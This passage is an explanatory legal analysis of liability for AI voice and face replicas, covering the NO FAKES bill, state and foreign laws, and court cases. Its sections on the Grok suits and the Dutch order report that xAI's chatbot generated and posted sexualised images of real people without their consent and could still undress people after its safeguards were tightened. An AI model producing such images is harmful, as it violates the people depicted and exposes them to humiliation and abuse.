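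Liability is easiest to establish for LoRA files. An uploader who trains an add-on to produce one actress's face has made a tool for replicating a specifically identified individual, and has little room to argue that it does anything else. The file called "Walter White" on Civitai reproduces Bryan Cranston's face, though its uploader might object that he had named a fictional character. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per file, regardless of how many people downloaded it. For the Civitai account that published 975 celebrity models, the minimum would total nearly $4.9 million if every person depicted sued and won. The bill covers only conduct after its enactment, so files already in circulation would create liability only if someone continued to distribute them.

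The company that published the underlying image model would owe nothing for the LoRA file, because the model itself is a general tool.

Under the federal bill, a general repository that hosts a file and qualifies as an online service can wait for a notice and then remove the file. A site whose primary function is distributing unlawful replica tools doesn't count as an online service, so it can't rely on the notice procedure and is liable as soon as it actually knows what a file is. Hugging Face, which hosts a vast range of ordinary models, would clearly fall into the first category, but a site set up to archive the celebrity models that Civitai deleted might fall into the second.

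The bill's duty to block later copies applies to works that contain a replica, such as videos, but not to tools. If another user uploads the same LoRA file the next day, the actress has to find it and send another notice, even though a fingerprint would identify an exact copy.

The federal tool clause probably doesn't cover nudification apps, because they work on anyone's photograph, even though they have far fewer legitimate uses than a voice model. A court would have good reason to reject a victim's argument that the user "specifically identified" her by uploading her picture. By the same argument, every user of a voice cloner identifies somebody by supplying a recording, so the safe harbour would protect almost nobody.

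The victim would have a better chance in Tennessee. If courts adopted the broad reading of "particular, identifiable individual", the maker of such an app could hardly claim to believe that the women in the photographs had agreed. Under either law, the victim could still sue the person who publishes the picture, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act separately requires platforms to remove it on request.

The European Union has banned AI nudification apps themselves. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. Legislators added it to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. A regulator can enforce it without finding a victim whom the app was built to depict or waiting for a victim to sue. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or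 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a ban is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing, but harder to apply to a general image model that becomes a nudification tool only after a user fine-tunes it at home.

### The employer and the contract

All these claims fail if the person agreed to the replica, so the outcome can depend on what counts as agreement. Under the NO FAKES bill, living people can license the right to their voice and likeness, even exclusively, but they cannot sell it outright, and creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy. A licence from a living adult is valid for at most ten years and must be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For a child, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the child turns 18.

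After a licence expires, a company may go on using replicas already in its films and recordings, within the original terms. This is sensible, because otherwise nobody could show a finished film after ten years. But the studio needs a new licence to put the actor's replica into a sequel after expiry.

Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, explains why the digital-rights group EFF signed a joint letter against the bill. EFF and its co-signers warn that a background actor who signs a release on set, or a user who clicks through a platform's terms of service, could hand over the right to their own face for years. EFF adds that entertainment workers are routinely asked to sign broad contracts about future use of their likenesses.

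The committee's version addresses some of this. It requires living adults to sign for themselves, whereas the bill as introduced let an authorised representative sign for them. A clause allowing "any use in any medium" would probably fail the requirement for a specific description. But American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so a click might still be enough, and a specific description can still be long. The bill also does nothing about bargaining power. Under an exclusive licence, an actor could even need a studio's permission to make a replica of herself for somebody else.

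California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a clause in an employment contract unenforceable if it allows a replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating the replica terms. New York adopted a very similar rule. The federal bill is stricter about vague wording, since a lawyer's presence would not make an unclear licence valid. It is more lenient with unions, since it would exempt licences under collective agreements that deal with digital replicas from its limits, including the ten-year maximum.

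Britain has no general right of publicity. A performer can sue for passing off if a replica misleads the public into thinking the performer endorsed a product, and can try data protection law or the terms of a contract. None of these was designed for an audiobook read in a cloned voice that isn't attributed to anyone. In November 2026 British performers were campaigning for stronger protection.

### What would remain of state law

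The NO FAKES bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as films and songs, but with large exceptions. State laws already in place on 2 January 2025 would survive if they cover replicas or the tools for making them. States could also keep or pass laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

The ELVIS Act, with its broader tool clause, would therefore remain in force beside the federal law, and a developer protected by the federal safe harbour could still face a claim in Tennessee. California's AB 1836 would also survive, because it took effect on 1 January 2025, one day before the cutoff. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, complained that the bill does not deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised. The bill's text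 supports this complaint, though the exceptions benefit people who already have rights under state law.

### The free-speech objections

A right to control realistic depictions of oneself can easily become a right to suppress criticism. The bill therefore exempts replicas in several kinds of work:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part
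- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for any of these works

None of the exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

Inserra objects that the list of exemptions is closed, so a lawful use that nobody thought of isn't exempt. He also objects that satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", because the First Amendment's protection of speech contains neither condition. During the committee's debate, Senator Peter Welch argued that the bill was needed to stop an AI-generated advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a member of Congress from his state, because the advertisement "was not satire". Inserra worries that politicians will decide which attacks on them are in good faith.

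The Constitution still overrides the statute, so a court would have to protect speech that the First Amendment covers even if the statute doesn't list it as an exception. The ELVIS Act reflects this by tying its own exceptions to the First Amendment. But a constitutional defence mainly helps people who can afford to go to court, and most disputes over replicas would end at the platform before getting that far.

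The more serious problem is that the bill encourages platforms to remove lawful parodies when they receive a notice. It imposes no penalty for removing one, but a platform that wrongly keeps a video up owes at least $25,000. Even a platform that was 90 per cent sure of winning would face an expected cost of at least $2,500, plus legal fees, over a video that may earn it a few dollars. EFF points out that the bill doesn't protect a platform's judgment about whether something is satire or news. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica owes only actual damages, but that doesn't help with an obvious replica that might be parody.

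Critics sometimes overstate how much platforms could owe. EFF warns that a platform that guesses wrong faces up to $750,000 per work, but that figure applies only if the platform has not made a good-faith effort to meet its duties. Inserra cites a trade association's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could create more than $1 billion in liability. That estimate assumes the maximum for every upload, which a work reaches only after 150 displays or copies at $5,000 each. A platform that refuses many notices could still worry that a court would see the refusals as a lack of good faith.

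The sponsors reply that the bill protects uploaders. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the 2026 version added the counter-notice procedure to protect free speech, along with an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a replica as unauthorised, or claims that no exception applies when one does, owes at least $25,000 per notice. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. These are real safeguards, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks them.

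However, the counter-notice is much weaker than the penalty. The uploader has to sign it in front of a notary, give an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform doesn't have to restore the material, but if it decides to, it sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notice. Someone who makes anonymous parodies of a powerful employer would have to give up their anonymity for a chance of getting one video back. The employer could also try the subpoena, which a clerk issues without a judge weighing the claim. Inserra warns that the subpoena could unmask whistleblowers and critics of governments.

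It is hard to predict how often complainants would abuse the system, because the studies of copyright notices that Inserra cites put the share of false or improper ones anywhere from 5 to 70 per cent. Likeness notices may be more prone to error than copyright notices, because a person who feels humiliated by a video is a poor judge of whether it is satire. The $25,000 penalty might deter some complainants, at least those with a lawyer to inform them of it.

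Inserra's objection to the tool clause is less convincing. He writes that the bill would make it illegal to build a tool capable of producing a likeness without authorisation, and imagines one person in an old photograph shutting down an app that animates pictures. But the safe harbour is meant for general tools like that app, which isn't designed to replicate anyone in particular. He argues more convincingly that small companies and open-source projects will struggle with the cost of compliance. A volunteer who runs a small model repository would have to assess legal notices that YouTube can pass to a department.

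Blackburn's office lists OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok, IBM and Disney among the bill's endorsers, along with SAG-AFTRA and the major record labels. Support from OpenAI and YouTube is unsurprising, since the safe harbour protects OpenAI's general models and YouTube already runs a likeness-detection system. The companies' endorsements suggest that they consider the bill's duties workable, but don't show that it is harmless to speech.

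### The bill's progress in 2026

The sponsors introduced this version on 20 May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts it as the bill's fourth appearance in about three years and notes a House companion bill, H.R. 8915. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Senate bill by voice vote on 18 June, but Roll Call reports that Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about speech. Padilla acknowledged that the text had improved substantially. Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, called the bill a "real compromise".

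On 30 September, the day the Tokyo court ruled for Tsuda, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might catch the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like *The Onion*. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech, and Coons said the bill had already been through hearings, technical review and committee amendment. Cruz had voted for it in committee and offered to keep working on it. After his objection, the sponsors would need either his agreement or time for a full debate to pass the bill.

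On 21 November, Bryan Lourd, the head of Creative Artists Agency, called on Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act in an essay for the *New York Times*. He argued that existing principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI replicas (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Lourd's agency represents performers who could license their likenesses under the new right, so it has a commercial interest in the bill as well as an interest in protecting its clients. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

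## What courts have decided about cloned voices and faces

The NO FAKES bill has stalled in the Senate, and no court appears to have issued a judgment under Tennessee's ELVIS Act yet. People suing over copied voices or faces have mostly relied on older, more general laws on identity, contracts and consumer protection. In the United States, courts and lawyers still start from a case about a human imitator.

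### Midler v. Ford

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted the original singers of popular 1970s songs to perform them in television commercials for Ford. Bette Midler's manager said she wasn't interested, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. Friends of Hedwig who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial showed neither Midler's name nor her picture.

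In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Judge Noonan, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected two grounds for Midler's claim. Copyright protects works fixed in a recording or on paper, and a voice is not such a work. California's likeness statute covered the use of a person's own voice, but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. Noonan found a third ground in California's judge-made law, which already let people sue over the commercial taking of their identity. The agency had tried to hire Midler first, which showed that her voice was valuable to it.

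The ruling covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The case went back for trial, and Midler won $400,000 from the agency, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*, a set of teaching notes. Her claim against Ford failed. According to the same notes, the singer Tom Waits won $2.6 million over an imitation of his voice in a Frito-Lay commercial.

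Cloning makes one of these conditions, deliberate imitation, easier to prove. A human sound-alike may resemble a star by chance, but a zero-shot clone needs a recording of somebody, and whoever supplied it chose whom to copy. The other conditions exclude most people. Steve Moser, the Florida sheriff's officer, is not a singer, his voice is not widely known, and the scammers who cloned it were not advertising anything.

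### Two voice actors and Lovo

Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, sells AI voice-overs. When Consumer Reports tested voice cloners, Lovo was one of those that asked customers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. But the two actors who sued Lovo, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, accuse the company itself of cloning their voices.

According to Lehrman and Sage, people working for Lovo hired them in 2019 and 2020 through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, under screen names that did not reveal the company. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the buyer would use his recordings only for its research project. Sage's buyer assured her that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage $400. In July 2023 they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo had been selling his voice to subscribers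 as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

The plaintiffs in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* sued in New York in May 2024. In July 2025, Judge Oetken (2025) decided which of their claims could continue. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the decision does not establish what Lovo did.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues |
| Using a voice for advertising or trade without written consent (New York Civil Rights Law) | Continues |
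| Misleading subscribers about their right to use the voices (New York consumer law) | Continues |
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording in promotions | Continues |
| Copyright: training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed |

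The copyright claim over the clones failed because American law lets people imitate the sounds of a recording as long as they don't copy the recording itself. The clone called "Kyle Snow" was used to generate sentences that Lehrman had never recorded. Oetken held that this rule covers advanced technology as well as impersonators, and that copyright doesn't protect something as abstract as a voice.

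The claim over training failed because the complaint never explained what training is, so the judge could not tell which of the actors' exclusive rights Lovo had allegedly infringed. He thought this might be easy to correct, and he left open whether training on the recordings could count as fair use. Winning this claim would help only people who own the copyright in recordings of themselves, as voice actors sometimes do.

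The part of the decision most useful to other people concerns the New York Civil Rights Law, under which a claimant has to show that someone used their voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without their written consent. The claimant doesn't have to be famous. Lovo argued that the law must exclude replicas of living people because the legislature had added a section on digital replicas of dead people in 2021. Oetken replied that New York's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a person's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention the living. The invented names also didn't protect Lovo if listeners could recognise the voices.

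Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. New York allows one year, normally counted from the first publication, and Lovo had been publishing the voices for longer than that. But a new publication restarts the one-year period. Oetken thought this exception might well apply, because a cloning program keeps producing new speech, whereas an advertiser who misuses a photograph usually publishes the same picture repeatedly.

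The contract claim depended on a few chat messages. Lovo objected that they did not name the company. Oetken held that a screen name can serve as a signature, and that the messages recorded the essential terms: what the actors would deliver, the price and the limits on use. If Lehrman and Sage had not asked how their recordings would be used, they would have had to rely on Fiverr's standard terms, which let buyers use voice-overs "for any purpose" except various kinds of commercials.

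The actors filed a new complaint three weeks later, and Lovo again asked Judge Oetken to dismiss the training claim, but he never ruled on the request. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). In Chapter 7, a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate can't include much for a class action, and the assets would cover little of what Lovo would owe if the actors won one. The company's trained models may also be among the assets for sale.

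### Customers who bought a cloned voice

Oetken noted that Lovo's subscribers could be liable for using the voices, even though they had paid for them. Courts in Beijing and Berlin have ruled differently on what such a customer owes.

In the Beijing case, a voice actor named Yin made a recording for one company, which passed it to a second. The second company used it to make a program that could read any text in Yin's voice, and a third company bought the program and put it into its own product. Yin found the voice in strangers' videos and traced it to the third company. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024 that a person's rights in their voice extend to an AI version if the public, or people in the relevant field, can recognise the voice from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation, according to a case summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

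Yin had asked the three companies for 600,000 yuan. The court ordered the first two to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The third had paid a reasonable price and had good reason to believe the voice was authorised, so it had to apologise but owed no money. Neither side appealed, according to ciplawyer.cn's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024).

The Berlin claimant was Manfred Lehmann, whom German audiences know as the voice of Bruce Willis. The published judgment omits the names, but IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025) identifies him. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos mocking the German government. The YouTuber argued, much as the Chinese company had, that he had the right to use the voice because he had bought it from an AI provider.

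The Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2025), still ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000. The provider could not sell rights that Lehmann had never given it. The main claim was for unjust enrichment, under which someone who has used another person's property without a right to it must pay what the use was worth. Unlike the money award in Beijing, this claim did not depend on whether the buyer was at fault, because the YouTuber had saved a licence fee whether or not he knew he owed one.

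German law also protects satire, and the court accepted that the videos were partly satirical. But they mocked ministers, not Lehmann or Willis. The court found that the YouTuber used the voice to attract viewers, whom the videos then directed to his online shop, where he sold "woke zero" T-shirts. He could still mock the government in another voice. A parody of Lehmann himself, with nothing for sale, would have been a harder case.

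The YouTuber also argued that listeners would think of Willis, not Lehmann. The judges found this far-fetched, because Germans know that Willis's films are dubbed, and some commenters had mentioned Lehmann by name. It was enough that a considerable part of the audience would think the man who dubs Willis had agreed to speak.

To set the fee, the court heard from an agent who had found work for Lehmann for years. The agent described Lehmann as the most-booked advertising voice in Germany and said that fees for a video started at about €1,800. The court accepted €2,000 per video, the full amount Lehmann had asked for. This method works well for people who sell their voice for a living. A private person would in principle have the same claim, but a court would have to decide what reasonable parties would have paid for a voice that nobody had hired before.

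### Orders against unknown people in India

Indian courts have been more willing than most to issue orders against unidentified people. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a list of websites and sellers, along with unknown persons, from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including with AI. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court issued a similar order for the singer Arijit Singh. Some defendants in his case offered tools for converting other voices into his, and the court held that offering such a tool without the celebrity's permission is itself a violation of the celebrity's rights. This ruling goes further than the federal bill in the United States, which protects general tools.

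These interim orders protect celebrities. The courts made them quickly and before any trial, so they are a weaker guide than the Berlin judgment to what would happen if a toolmaker contested the case. An order against unknown persons works mainly through the instructions it gives platforms and domain registrars, and it has no effect on a model that somebody runs at home.

### The suits over Grok

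The best-known suits over faces concern Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk's social network X let people ask Grok for an altered picture underneath somebody's post, and Grok would publish the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026.

Tech Policy Press' *Breaking down a class action lawsuit filed over Grok undressing controversy* describes a plaintiff who is not famous. Her suit alleges that a sexualised picture of her stayed up for three days, more than a hundred people viewed it, and X refused to remove it when she complained. She feared that her employer or colleagues would see it, and a licence fee would not be a sensible measure of that harm.

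Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab, and that when she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. Her allegations are unproven. A picture altered only to remove a hijab would probably not be an intimate image under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though for her it is a serious violation.

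Much of the litigation against xAI so far has been about where the cases should be heard and whether the plaintiffs must give their names. xAI wants the cases heard in Texas. In July, a California judge let a group of women sue under pseudonyms because the judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September, the same judge refused to pause their proposed class action or move it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January. By July, a federal judge there had refused to delay the transfer to Texas of a suit that appears to be hers (Mealey's, 2026, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*). None of these rulings decides whether xAI is liable.

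xAI puts the responsibility on its users. According to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026), the company sued a man in July who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. The argument that users are responsible, like any defence under Section 230, is weaker for Grok than for an ordinary platform, because xAI's own software made the images and, the plaintiffs say, also posted them.

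In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon also sued Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation. Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards is an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A state can bring such a case without asking any victim to identify herself or pay a lawyer.

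### Ordering a company to change its service

A Dutch court has ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating non-consensual nude images. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, brought summary proceedings in Amsterdam with the support of a fund for crime victims. xAI replied that it could not prevent all abuse and had tightened its safeguards in January. But Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that a courtroom demonstration on 9 March showed Grok could still undress people in pictures. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images*, xAI did not dispute that Grok had made one such video without checking whether the person in it had consented.

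On 26 March the court prohibited Grok from generating or distributing sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok while people could still use it to make illegal content. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, the penalty is €100,000 a day up to €10 million, a cap it would reach after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) interprets the order as worldwide in practice, because Grok cannot tell where the person in a picture lives. The order doesn't specify a technical solution, so xAI could address this by finding a way to determine where the person lives or by adding a live consent check like the one ByteDance introduced.

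Minnesota banned AI nudification by statute in May 2026, and xAI sued to block the ban days before it took effect. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) as reasoning that a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before he ruled.

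None of these courts ordered a company to delete a model. In Beijing, the companies had already withdrawn the product with Yin's voice, and Lehmann asked only for money because the YouTuber had promised to stop. But in a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, which it could do because it controlled the models.

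### Suing over a model that anyone can run

The people who won money in these cases sued defendants who were easy to find: an advertising agency, two Chinese companies and a YouTuber with a shop. xAI could presumably identify the user it sued from their account, but someone who makes a replica with a downloaded model has no such account with the developer. The platform may have their details if they publish the replica, but if they send it privately or use it on the phone, the victim may be unable to identify anyone to sue.

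Court orders are also harder to enforce when the defendant is abroad. The Amsterdam order has force because X does business in the Netherlands and wants to continue. An American court might well refuse to collect the daily penalty, since American states generally don't enforce foreign fines. A hobbyist in another country who uploads a LoRA file of a Dutch woman has no Dutch business to lose, and so has less reason to comply with such an order.

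Suing also takes time and money. Lehmann's lawyer first wrote to the YouTuber in September 2023, and the judgment came almost two years later. Lehmann could recover his legal costs because the loser normally pays them in Germany. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers even if it wins, and few lawyers would take a case worth €4,000. People without a famous voice have better prospects when someone else sues for them, as Offlimits did. It obtained its court order within three months of the January images.

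With an open-weight model, such an organisation would have to take action against the developer. A class action against xAI is now testing this approach. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that the suit also names Stability AI, which published Stable Diffusion in 2022. The plaintiffs, some of them minors, allege that Stability AI trained the model on a dataset containing explicit material, released the model without adequate safeguards, and later weakened a more restrictive version after users complained. They say this encouraged a range of modified apps for making abusive images.

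The plaintiffs will have to connect a model published in 2022 with particular pictures that other people made years later, probably with versions that Stability AI had no part in. The company can argue that those people's actions relieve it of responsibility. The strongest evidence against the company may be its retreat from the stricter version, which suggests that it knew how to make misuse harder and chose not to. If the plaintiffs win, a court could award damages and order Stability AI to stop distributing the model, but it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.
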